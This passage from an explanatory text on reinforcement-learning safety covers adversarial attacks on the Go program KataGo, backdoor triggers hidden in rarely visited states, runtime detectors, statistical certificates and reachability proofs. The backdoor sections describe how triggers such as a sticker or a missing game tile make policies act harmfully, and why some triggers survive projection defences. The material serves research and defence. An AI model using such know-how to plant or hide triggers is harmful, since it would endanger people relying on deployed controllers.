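Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by being a better player. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

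KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of each game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer attributes the weakness to a lack of data. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of later Go research, he writes that rings of this kind are rare in self-play and that lessons from other capturing fights don't carry over to them well enough. These positions would then be a sparsely visited region of state space, though he gives no count. The first attempt at a defence supports his explanation. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from cyclic positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version, which searched only 32 positions per move.

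### Defences and new attacks

The protection didn't extend to variants of the attack. After further training, the same attacker won 47 per cent of games against that version searching 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on cyclic positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

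| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
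| Nine rounds of retraining | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic variant | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attacks, but retraining made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker was almost harmless once the defended program searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Nearly all the successful attacks used rings that differed in size, location or the stones inside them. Human players find these variants about equally easy to defend against, so the networks apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning a general defence.

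The vision transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is more likely, because a program that only meets copies of itself may never explore such positions. They suggest training against many different opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this idea in a two-player fighting game. Policies trained against a varied pool of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained as a single player, but a newly trained attacker still beat each of them more than half the time. In games with several parties, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that retrained victims lost their protection when the attackers also retrained and their number changed.

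The "gift" attack shows that a position can look familiar and still be dangerous. KataGo gives away two stones in a common shape where this is normally harmless, but a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer estimates that the choice between versions of this rule makes no difference in over 99.9 per cent of positions. The network receives the rule as an input, but its predictions in the gift positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. A measure of familiarity based on the shape of the stones would not have flagged these positions.

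### Backdoors hidden in unvisited states

A backdoor is a weak spot that the person training the policy creates deliberately. The policy behaves well in ordinary runs but takes harmful actions when a particular signal, the *trigger*, appears in its observations. A backdoor is easy to hide in states that ordinary runs never visit, because changing the policy's actions there doesn't affect its performance in normal tests.

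Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving policy that crashes the car when its camera sees a special sticker. They consider a user who has downloaded a policy and can't afford to retrain it, but can run it for a while in a place without triggers. Their defence has three steps:

1. Record $n$ states from these clean runs.
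2. Find the $d$ directions in which the recorded states vary most. These directions span the *safe subspace*.
3. During use, project every observation onto the safe subspace before the policy receives it, which removes any component in the other directions.

In one test, on a boxing game, the state consisted of 32 bytes of memory, one of which was always zero in normal play. The trigger was setting that byte to 255. Clean states don't vary in that direction, so the projection sets the byte back to zero.

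If $V^*$ is the value of the best policy without triggers and $V$ the value of the protected policy with them, then with high probability

$$V^* - V \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean states in direction $i$, so the sum measures how much of that variance the projection discards. The constant $L$ limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change between nearby states. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from estimating the subspace from a finite sample, and the number of clean states needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no return can exceed 100, so the first term is informative only if $L$ times the square root is below 0.01.

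The guarantee assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions and that the triggered observations are not too large on average. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same defence to policies that manage mobile networks. It reports 100 per cent recovery with as few as eight clean states, but it also confines the triggers to the discarded directions.

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested a case where the assumption fails. They used Breakout, a game where the player knocks tiles out of a wall with a ball, and their trigger was a missing tile where the game's mechanics would not produce a gap. The projection did not remove the trigger, and the policy still misbehaved. The defence also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the policy.

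A subspace contains far more than the states that span it. For instance, all the ladder's rungs lie on one line, so projecting onto the line through rungs 0 to 7 leaves rung 15 unchanged. A trigger that combines familiar elements in an unfamiliar way can survive projection for the same reason. Bharti and colleagues also note that others have built backdoors that respond to a sequence of moves by an opponent. The observations are then genuine, so there is no altered signal to remove.

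### Alarms during operation

A detector computes a score for each state or step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One common score is *ensemble disagreement*, which measures how far predictions differ among several networks trained on the same task with different starting weights or resampled data. The predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful, but they can also agree where there are none. For example, straight lines fitted to resampled versions of the ladder's data would agree fairly closely on rung 15, whatever the true chance of a prize there.

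A density detector raises an alarm when a state's probability density, under a model of the recorded data, falls below a threshold. If 1 per cent of ordinary states fall below the threshold, a drone that checks fifty states per second averages one false alarm every two seconds. It is better to calibrate on whole runs. An engineer can record the lowest density in each of 99 ordinary runs and use the lowest of these values as the threshold. If the next run comes from the same conditions, it has at most a 1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm. This method controls false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration runs contain no failures.

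A different test uses a learned dynamics model to predict the next state, then compares the prediction with the next reading. This can reveal the extra weight of a camera even if every state looks ordinary, but separating a small change from noise takes time. Suppose prediction errors in vertical speed normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s, and the camera shifts them by 0.5 cm/s. A single error is too noisy to reveal the shift. The average of 50 independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.14 cm/s, so the shift stands out, but collecting them takes another second of flight.

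Activity inside the policy network can also help detect when a policy has left the visited region. Vyas and colleagues trained a policy to cross a grid with randomly placed lava, and gave it a backdoor that made it walk into the lava when some squares formed a cross. They trained nine simple classifiers on the activity of 64 artificial neurons during 10,000 episodes without triggers. The classifiers detected up to 92 per cent of episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of clean episodes. The result is promising because training the classifiers required no examples of the trigger, but it comes from one simulated task and one kind of trigger.

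Detection and false-alarm rates can be misleading when triggers are rare. Suppose a detector catches about 90 per cent of episodes that contain a trigger and raises false alarms on about 3 per cent of the rest. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, 10,000 episodes contain about ten. The detector catches about nine of them but also raises about 300 false alarms, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms are real. An operator who checks every alarm may soon stop taking them seriously.

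### Reliability networks

Random network distillation can also supply a score, which is the error of a network trained to match a fixed random one. Yoshioka and Hashimoto tested it on their point-mass task and found two problems. The error isn't guaranteed to be large in unknown states, and in some areas it was low before any training. Its range also depends on the random starting weights, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

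They therefore proposed a *reliability network* that starts with no confidence anywhere. It consists of a reference network and an evaluator network with identical structures and starting weights. The reliability of a state $s$ is

$$R(s) = \frac{|f_{\text{ref}}(s) - f_{\text{eval}}(s)|}{1 + |f_{\text{ref}}(s) - f_{\text{eval}}(s)|}$$

Before training, the evaluator and the reference network have equal outputs, and the reliability score is zero in every state. Training leaves the reference network fixed and changes the evaluator to increase the difference between their outputs on states the controller has trained on. The reliability score approaches 1 as this difference grows.

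The evaluator uses the same weights for all states, so raising the score in trained states can also raise it elsewhere. To counter this, training also lowers the score on randomly generated states. As a result, the scores of states from older experience gradually fall unless the controller trains on similar states again. This is useful because the controller's network may also have lost what it learned about those states.

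In the point-mass task, reliability was high within the range of the starting positions, especially when the reliability networks received features from the controller's own network instead of the raw state. Yoshioka and Hashimoto also improved performance by switching between several trained controllers according to their reliability. However, the score depends on where the random states fall. A point mass has only two position and two velocity coordinates, so random samples cover its state space fairly well. For a drone's twelve coordinates or a camera image, most unvisited states would be far from any random sample, so their scores would again be extrapolations.

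### Whether the policy can stay in familiar states

All these detectors use only the present state or the latest step. But a state can be familiar even though every way of continuing from it leads somewhere unfamiliar. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes the *Lyapunov density model*, which takes this into account. It combines a density model with the idea behind Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to show that a system will stay within a region.

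Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of a state-action pair in the data and $f(s,a)$ the next state. The model starts with $G(s,a) = -\log P(s,a)$, which is high for rare pairs, and repeatedly applies the update

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}$$

The minimum selects the most familiar way to continue from the next state. If even that continuation is less familiar than the current pair, the pair's value rises to match the continuation's. After enough updates, $G(s,a)$ gives the highest density that the controller can stay above for the rest of the run if it starts with action $a$.

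Suppose recordings of a drone flying towards a wall contain two actions in state A, accelerating (30 per cent of the records) and braking (20 per cent). A safety pilot always took over after the drone accelerated, and the recordings stopped there, so the best available next action has a density of only 0.001. After braking, the drone can continue indefinitely with densities of at least 0.1.

| Action in state A | Density | Initial $G$ | Final $G$ | Density the drone can stay above |
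|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| Brake | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

A density threshold of 0.05 allows both braking and accelerating, and even favours accelerating. The same threshold on $G$ corresponds to a limit of 3.0 and allows only braking. An ordinary density alarm would go off one step later, when no familiar action was left.

Kang and her co-workers tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood glucose control. A learned Lyapunov density model outperformed an ordinary density threshold on several of these tasks. Performance depended heavily on the choice of threshold. On the hopping task, a loose threshold let the robot exploit errors in its learned model and fall over, while a very strict one kept it standing still.

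The exact guarantee requires knowing the data density and the system's dynamics. In practice, a neural network learns $G$ from the same recordings as the controller, so $G$ can also be wrong in unfamiliar states. According to Kang's post, a weaker guarantee still holds if the learning errors are small, but the recordings alone don't show how large the errors are outside the region they cover. The method also can't stop a sudden gust of wind from pushing the system into unfamiliar states, because it assumes that the controller's actions determine the next state.

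### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if something can act on it. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing a car over to a human operator. Another option is a simpler controller that performs worse but has been proven safe within a known region. In this arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, the learned policy controls the system in normal use, and a monitor switches to the simpler controller when necessary.

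The monitor has to switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still recover the system. Before each step, the monitor can predict the state that the learned policy's action will lead to. If the simpler controller could not recover from that state, it takes over immediately. Unlike a test of familiarity, this check does not compare the state with the training data.

The alarm may still come too late. A drone flying at 10 m/s that can slow down by 5 m/s every second needs 10 metres to stop. If the detector averages its readings over one second, the drone flies another 10 metres before the alarm. It must therefore be at least 20 metres from a wall when the problem begins, even if the backup controller works perfectly. In the Go games, a monitor that relied on KataGo's estimate would often have raised the alarm only one move before the capture, when the ring could no longer be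 saved.

The backup controller can also fail in the states where the monitor switches to it. A proof that the backup is safe holds only under the conditions it assumes, which for a drone might include a certain weight, limited wind and accurate sensors. If the heavy camera caused the alarm, the backup has to fly the heavier drone too. If the tilt sensor is stuck, both controllers receive the same false reading unless the backup has its own sensor. Engineers can test some of these handovers in a simulator by starting the backup from states where the learned policy failed, but the simulator has to be accurate in those states.

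Unfamiliar states are often harmless, and unnecessary handovers cause problems of their own. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent per flight, a fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day would abandon about 30 of them. Gleave and colleagues tested how trained policies performed against opponents unlike any in training, which moved at random or did nothing. These opponents won less than 1 per cent of games in sumo wrestling and in the runner-and-blocker game, but 30 to 50 per cent in a football penalty shoot-out. A detector that measures only familiarity could raise the same alarm in all three games.

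## What recorded trajectories can certify

Before using a policy, engineers have to decide from test runs whether it is safe enough. They can base the decision on a statistical certificate, a statement with a chosen confidence that a property holds in at least a given share of runs. The certificate applies only to future runs from the same source as the test runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose some rungs of the ladder may be rotten, and a run fails if a rung breaks. No rung broke in the 10,000 recorded runs. If each run had a probability $\varepsilon$ of failing, the chance of seeing no failure would be $(1-\varepsilon)^{10{,}000}$, which is 5 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.0003$. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95 per cent, so the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.0003. For $n$ runs without a failure,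 the limit is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure in the 10,000 runs would raise the limit to 0.00047.

The runs have to be independent. A drone's 10,000 flights on one calm afternoon provide little evidence about its failure rate in wind, because they all share the same weather.

The limit also holds only for the recording policy and a start on rung 0. Suppose rung 10 always breaks. The recording policy reaches it once in about 170,000 runs, so its failure rate is well below the limit of 0.0003. A policy that climbs with probability 0.9 reaches rung 10, and therefore fails, in 35 per cent of runs. The recordings probably contain no sign of this danger, because the expected number of visits to rung 10 in them is only 0.06.

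A certificate can still give a useful limit after a small change of policy. If the new policy climbs with probability 0.33 instead of 0.3, no complete run is more than $1.1^{15} \approx 4.2$ times as likely as before. The new failure rate is then at most 4.2 times the old limit, or about 0.0013. This ratio is the whole-run counterpart of the concentrability coefficient for state-action pairs, and it grows quickly as the climbing probability rises. Above a climbing probability of about 0.52, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the failure rate.

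### Two systems that produce the same data

A cleverer procedure would not solve the problem of rung 10. Imagine two ladders, A and B, that differ only in that rung, which is sound on A and breaks on B. For the policy that climbs with probability 0.9, A is perfectly safe and B fails in 35 per cent of runs. The probability of recording a particular run is

$$\mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

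where $\mu$ is the distribution of start states and $\pi_b$ is the recording policy. The ladders share the same start and the same recording policy, and their transition probabilities differ only at rung 10. Every factor is therefore equal unless the run reaches that rung, and any dataset without rung 10 is equally likely on both ladders. A certification procedure has only the dataset to work with. On such data it accepts A exactly as often as it accepts B, so it can't certify one and reject the other.

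This would be true for any number of runs if the recording policy could never reach rung 10, but it occasionally gets there, and 10,000 runs have a 5.7 per cent chance of including a visit. If a procedure wrongly certifies B at most 5 per cent of the time, it can certify A at most $5 + 5.7 \approx 11$ per cent of the time. It therefore withholds a certificate from A, which is safe, at least about 89 per cent of the time.

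Zhang and Xu state the general result as "Coverage is necessary for global certification" in their September 2026 preprint, *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* They study recurrent neural networks, which keep a running summary of past inputs. Their certificates guarantee that a small set of tests can distinguish any two summaries that lead to different futures. They prove that if the data-collecting policy never visits some region, its trajectories alone cannot support a valid certificate for the whole space without assumptions about the system. The theorem concerns audits of recurrent networks, but its proof uses the same pair of systems and applies directly to control policies.

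The argument no longer applies if engineers can start the system in any state they choose. In a simulated pendulum task, Zhang and Xu started runs from 75 combinations of angle and speed and recorded nine yes-or-no outcomes for each run, such as whether the pole was still upright after a set time. Running each combination 500 times produced 337,500 outcomes in about 44 seconds. The number of outcomes needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions, and one of their schedules requires about 10 billion for four dimensions. Their guarantee also assumes that every state in the domain behaves much like one of the chosen start states. Real hardware limits the choice of start states too, since few engineers would start a drone test in a steep dive near the ground.

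Another option is to assume that one formula with a few unknown numbers describes the whole system. If every rung had the same chance of breaking, the 14,300 rung visits without a break would limit that chance to about 0.0002 per visit. The policy that climbs with probability 0.9 visits about eight rungs per run, so its failure rate would be at most about 0.002. This limit depends entirely on the assumption, which is false on ladder B. Known equations of motion, or a known limit on how much behaviour can differ between nearby states, can also support proofs that go beyond the data.

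Zhang and Xu also mention assumptions about mixing, which is how quickly the influence of a system's starting state fades. If it fades quickly, engineers can treat distant stretches of one long recording as nearly independent. They still need a minimum share of visits to each region, so fast mixing helps with rarely visited regions but not with unvisited ones.

### The chance of meeting something new

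Engineers can also estimate how often future runs will enter a state that is missing from the data. The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Sort $n$ independent observations into types, and let $N_1$ be the number of types that occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next observation belongs to a new type is

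$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

If each observation is removed in turn, its type is missing from the remaining observations in exactly $N_1$ cases, so this fraction is how often one observation is new compared with the rest.

The same check works for whole runs. Suppose 10,000 independent drone flights pass through a grid of cells, and 1,200 of them enter at least one cell that no other flight enters. The estimated chance that the next flight will enter a new cell is then 12 per cent.

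In the ladder example, a run's type is the highest rung it reaches. If five runs ended on rung 6 and two on rung 7, no type occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the true chance of going above rung 7 is 0.0066 per cent. An estimate of zero therefore needs a margin, which splitting the data can provide. If the first 5,000 runs include a visit to rung 7 and none of the other 5,000 goes higher, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.06 per cent on the chance of going above rung 7.

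The ordinary estimate is too low when successive records depend on each other. If a drone spends ten seconds in an otherwise unvisited cell during one long flight, that cell has 500 records, so it does not count towards $N_1$ even though the drone went there only once. In 2024, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj proposed a windowed version, which checks whether each record's cell occurs anywhere outside a window of time around that record. With a window longer than ten seconds on each side, all 500 records count as new. In an hour of flight with 180,000 records, they add 0.28 percentage points to the estimate. The window has to be long enough that records outside it are nearly independent of the record at its centre, so choosing it requires some knowledge of the mixing time.

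These estimates hold only while the policy and the environment stay the same. A policy that climbs with probability 0.9 goes above rung 7 in 43 per cent of runs, whatever the estimate was for the recording policy. A heavier camera or a windier site can also take a drone into new cells more often. Because the estimate measures only how often new states are reached, it limits the failure rate only if separate evidence shows that the policy is safe in the states already visited.

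### Why rare failures take so many runs

If a failure has probability $p$ per run, testers need about $3/p$ runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They need about $100/p$ runs to estimate its probability with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value. If rung 10 always breaks, testers need about 500,000 runs of the recording policy for that chance of seeing a failure and about 17 million to estimate its probability that precisely.

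In a simulator, testers can reduce the number of runs they need by making the rare event more common and correcting for the change with importance sampling. Suppose they run the ladder with a climbing probability of 0.9. A run that ends when rung 10 breaks then gets a weight of $(0.3/0.9)^{10}$, or about one in 59,000. Since 35 per cent of the test runs fail, the weighted average is 5.9 in a million, which is the correct rate. About 190 runs are enough for a standard error of 10 per cent, instead of 17 million. To test a drone's policy, engineers would leave the policy unchanged and make strong gusts more common.

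This saving depends on knowing where failures happen. Suppose letting go on rung 0 also injures the climber one time in 1,000. The recording policy lets go there in 70 per cent of runs, so this failure is about 120 times as common as a break on rung 10. The test policy lets go there in only 10 per cent of runs, so 190 test runs have about a 2 per cent chance of including such an injury. The testers would probably report far too low a total failure rate, with a small estimated error.

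### Searching for failures

If the aim is to find failures, not to measure how often they occur, testers can start the policy in difficult states. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that had learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their method works in three steps:

1. A search program tries sequences of actions until it completes the level. Whenever the character dies, the program goes back and tries something else.
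2. The program marks the states where it had to turn back. In these *boundary states*, the character can still survive, but a wrong action can make death unavoidable.
3. The testers replay the successful route up to a boundary state and let the trained agent take over for 40 steps. They repeat each test ten times and record how often the agent dies.

An agent with a large set of actions failed about 38 per cent of the basic tests, while one with two actions failed 10 per cent. The first agent failed least at the early boundary states, which it had explored the most. This fits the idea that frequent visits make a policy more reliable, although the early part of the level may also be easier. Tests that started slightly before or after a boundary state revealed further failures. Finding the route took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster.

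The search program has to repeat actions because their outcomes can be random. To see an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$, it needs

$$\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions, which is 22 for $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$. With $p = 0.0003$ and $c = 0.95$, the same formula gives the 10,000 runs in the rule of three. The confidence applies to one outcome at a time. If there are 100 such outcomes in different places, the chance of seeing all of them with 22 repetitions each is only about 0.003 per cent.

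The 38 per cent figure leaves out how often the agent enters boundary states on its own, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary play. Similarly, starting the climber on rung 10 reveals the rotten rung at once, but engineers also need the chance of reaching rung 10 to calculate a failure rate. That chance is one in 170,000 under one policy and 35 per cent under another.

Fuzzing tests software by making many small changes to a program's inputs and keeping the promising variants for further changes. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) applies it to the start states of learned policies. The program keeps a changed start if it lowers the total reward or produces an unfamiliar sequence of states. It measures familiarity with density models of single states and of pairs of successive states. In 12 hours, it tested about 3,477 changed starts on a simulated self-driving car and found about 162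 that led to crashes. Two hours of random starts had produced one crash. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it found about 136 collisions in about 162,000 attempts.

A later replication weakens the case for the familiarity measure. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found severe bugs in the original code. In a navigation task, for example, the program stored the final states of runs instead of their start states. They rewrote the method and tested it on seven tasks. It found failures, but in most cases a version without the familiarity measure found more. A fall in reward was usually a better guide to failures than novelty, at least when novelty is measured this way, so novel states are not necessarily the ones where a policy fails.

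*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that searches for failures by combining and altering whole runs, guided by a model that predicts which runs will fail. On two standard control tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, the method found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of runs. It keeps the search manageable by grouping states for which the agent's value estimates are similar. However, if the agent wrongly assigns similar values to a safe state and a dangerous one, the method can put them in the same group.

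A search that finds no failure cannot certify a policy by the rule of three, because its test runs do not follow the distribution of ordinary runs and each test depends on the results of earlier ones. Engineers can instead use the search to find failures, repair them, and then certify the repaired policy on a fresh set of ordinary runs.

### Certificates learned from trajectories

Control engineers often prove safety with a *barrier certificate*, a function $V$ of the state that separates the start states from the unsafe ones. Finding such a function normally requires a model of the system. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, instead train a neural network to represent $V$, using only recorded trajectories of $T$ steps. For safety, $V$ must be at most zero in all start states and positive in all unsafe states. Along each trajectory it must also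 satisfy

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) < \frac{1}{T}\Big(\inf_{\text{unsafe}} V - \sup_{\text{start}} V\Big)$$

If the highest value of $V$ among start states is $-1$, the lowest among unsafe states is 1, and there are 100 steps, $V$ must rise by less than 0.02 per step. It then rises by less than 2 in total, so the trajectory cannot reach an unsafe state.

The network satisfies this condition on the training trajectories, but a new trajectory might violate it. The algorithm keeps a list of the training trajectories that determined the result. Training on these alone would produce the same network. If the list is short, most trajectories made no difference, and a new one probably wouldn't either. A formula uses the length of the list to limit the probability that a new trajectory violates the condition.

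The table shows the average limits from 1,000 trajectories at 99.999 per cent confidence. The last column comes from counting failed trajectories directly. When there are no failures, its limit follows the rule of three, with 11.5 in place of 3 because the confidence is higher.

| Property | Limit with a learned certificate | Limit from counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.026 | 0.011 |
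| Avoids the unsafe region | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Does both | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Avoids the unsafe region, system with eight coordinates | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Avoids a larger unsafe region that some runs enter | 0.387 | 0.038 |

Counting gave a tighter limit every time. It was also much faster on the harder problems. For the second row, counting took 6 seconds, while training the certificate took about two hours. For the system with eight coordinates, training was faster, taking 0.3 seconds compared with 2.3 for counting. In the last row, the observed failure rate was only 1.3 per cent. Counting is therefore the better choice for engineers who need only a failure rate. A certificate is worth learning because $V$ describes how close each state is to danger, and Rickard and colleagues hope to use it to design controllers.

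They also compared their method with an earlier one that can guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that no run enters the unsafe region. The earlier method requires far more data and knowledge of how fast the system's behaviour can change. For a motor with two coordinates, it used 257,149 samples to reach 99 per cent confidence. With 1,000 trajectories, the new method showed at the same confidence that the risk of entering the unsafe region was at most 1 per cent. For a system with four coordinates, the earlier method gave no useful guarantee even with $10^{19}$ samples.

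The learned certificate needs no data from inside the unsafe region, because $V$ only has to be positive there. It bounds how often runs enter the region but gives no information about what happens after they do. The bound applies only to new runs with the same controller and the same distribution of start states and disturbances as the recorded ones. In unvisited regions, $V$ is an extrapolation, like any other neural network output.

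*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses learned barriers to decide where a policy needs more training. The method draws a strict and a loose boundary around the safe states and calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run breaks the safety rule. It then trains the policy again from start states that tend to lead into the area between the boundaries.

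On a pole-balancing task, the lower and upper bounds were 0.21 and 0.48 after ordinary training. Targeted training then reduced them to 0.10 and 0.15, while the same amount of further ordinary training gave 0.21 and 0.43. On a simulated four-legged robot, targeted training reduced the bounds from 0.11 and 0.41 to 0.09 and 0.18. The policy itself changed between the measurements, so part of the improvement comes from a safer policy rather than better knowledge of the old one. An upper bound of 0.15 is still far too high for a drone that carries parcels over a street. Like the other certificates, this one assumes that runs in use have the same distribution as the sampled runs.

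### What regulators ask of the data

For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect failures that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years. Manufacturers therefore have to combine tests with analysis of the design.

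The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also addresses data coverage in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). It asks applicants to define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The data must be complete, meaning that they sufficiently cover this domain, and representative, meaning that their distribution resembles the one in actual use. A statistical certificate needs representative data. Completeness addresses the problem of the two ladders, because representative data may contain no example of a rare but dangerous condition.

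The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any component failing, for example when a camera system makes an error in an unusual scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't set a single test distance for all vehicles.

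Neither document can establish coverage by listing only external conditions, because a controller's actions also determine which states it reaches. Recorded flights can include every combination of wind, light and altitude in the domain and still contain none of the steep, fast descents a new policy would make.

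## Proofs that cover states no trajectory has visited

Recordings alone can't certify a state that no trajectory has visited, so any proof about such a state needs an assumption about the system, such as how smoothly its behaviour changes or what its equations of motion are.

### Covering a region with tested states

Suppose engineers measure a safety margin for each start state they test, such as a drone's smallest distance from a wall during the run. Suppose also that the margin is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between start states. A test with margin $m$ then covers every start state within a distance of $m/L$, because the margin cannot fall below zero there.

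On the ladder, suppose a load test shows that rung 7 could bear 60 kg more than the climber's weight, and that the strength of neighbouring rungs differs by at most 10 kg. Rung 10 therefore has at least 30 kg to spare, so it can't be rotten. Rung 12 has at least 10 kg to spare, but the test doesn't show whether rungs 14 and 15 would hold. A record showing only that rung 7 held would give no margin, so it would cover no other rung.

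The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. If $m = 0.1$ everywhere, $L = 1$, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm), each test covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so five tests per coordinate cover a range of length 1.

| Coordinates | Tests to cover a unit cube |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 6 | 15,625 |
| 12 | about 244 million |

If $L$ were 2, twelve coordinates would need a trillion tests. Real margins also shrink towards zero at the edge of the safe region, so no finite number of tests can cover the region right up to its edge.

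Tests can show that an assumed $L$ is too small but never that it is large enough. If two states 0.1 apart have margins that differ by 0.3, $L$ must be at least 3, but the margin could still drop more steeply between any two tested states. Engineers therefore have to derive $L$ from the physics of the system and the structure of the controller.

### Certifying a drone's path

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to whole trajectories in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*. They look for the *reach-avoid set*, which contains every state from which a controller can reach a target without breaking a constraint, under any disturbance within a stated limit. A reward function $r(x)$ is positive exactly when $x$ is in the target, and a constraint function $c(x)$ is positive exactly when $x$ satisfies the constraints.

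They first train a value network whose output should be positive exactly in the reach-avoid set. Because the network can be wrong, they then certify states separately:

1. Simulate the learned policy from a state $\bar x_0$ without disturbances, and store its path $\bar x_t$ and its commands.
2. Calculate how far a disturbed run could stray from this path if it started within $\varepsilon_x$ of $\bar x_0$ and followed the same commands.
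3. Certify all those start states if, at some step, even the worst possible deviation leaves the system in the target, with no constraint broken on the way.

The largest deviation after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t = L_x^t\,\varepsilon_x + L_d\,\varepsilon_d \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} L_x^\tau$$

where $\varepsilon_d$ limits the size of the disturbance, and $L_x$ and $L_d$ limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the disturbance. The certificate requires $r(\bar x_t) > L_r\Delta_t$ at some step $t$ and $c(\bar x_\tau) > L_c\Delta_\tau$ at every step up to $t$, where $L_r$ and $L_c$ are the Lipschitz constants of $r$ and $c$.

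With $L_x = 1.05$, $\varepsilon_x = 0.1$ and $L_d\varepsilon_d = 0.01$, the deviation can reach 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.10 after 30, so long paths need wide margins. A second version of the certificate uses second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation, to search a tighter set of possible states for the worst case. This version takes longer but can certify more states.

In the main experiment, one small drone had to overtake another on the way to a gate. The state had 12 coordinates (three for position and three for velocity per drone). The other drone's acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². The second experiment simulated overtaking on a highway, with ten coordinates. The table gives the learned policy's success rate under random disturbances.

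| Start states drawn from | Drone race | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value network considers safe | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| Set certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

In the drone race, the policy failed from about one in nine of the states that the value network classified as safe, so the separate certificate was needed. Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified start states, and overtaking succeeded from all of them. This count excludes a few crashes caused by low batteries or by sunlight disturbing the tracking cameras.

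The certificate proves only that the stored commands work when a controller plays them back unchanged. The policy itself would react to disturbances and follow a different path, so its perfect score is good experimental evidence but not part of the proof.

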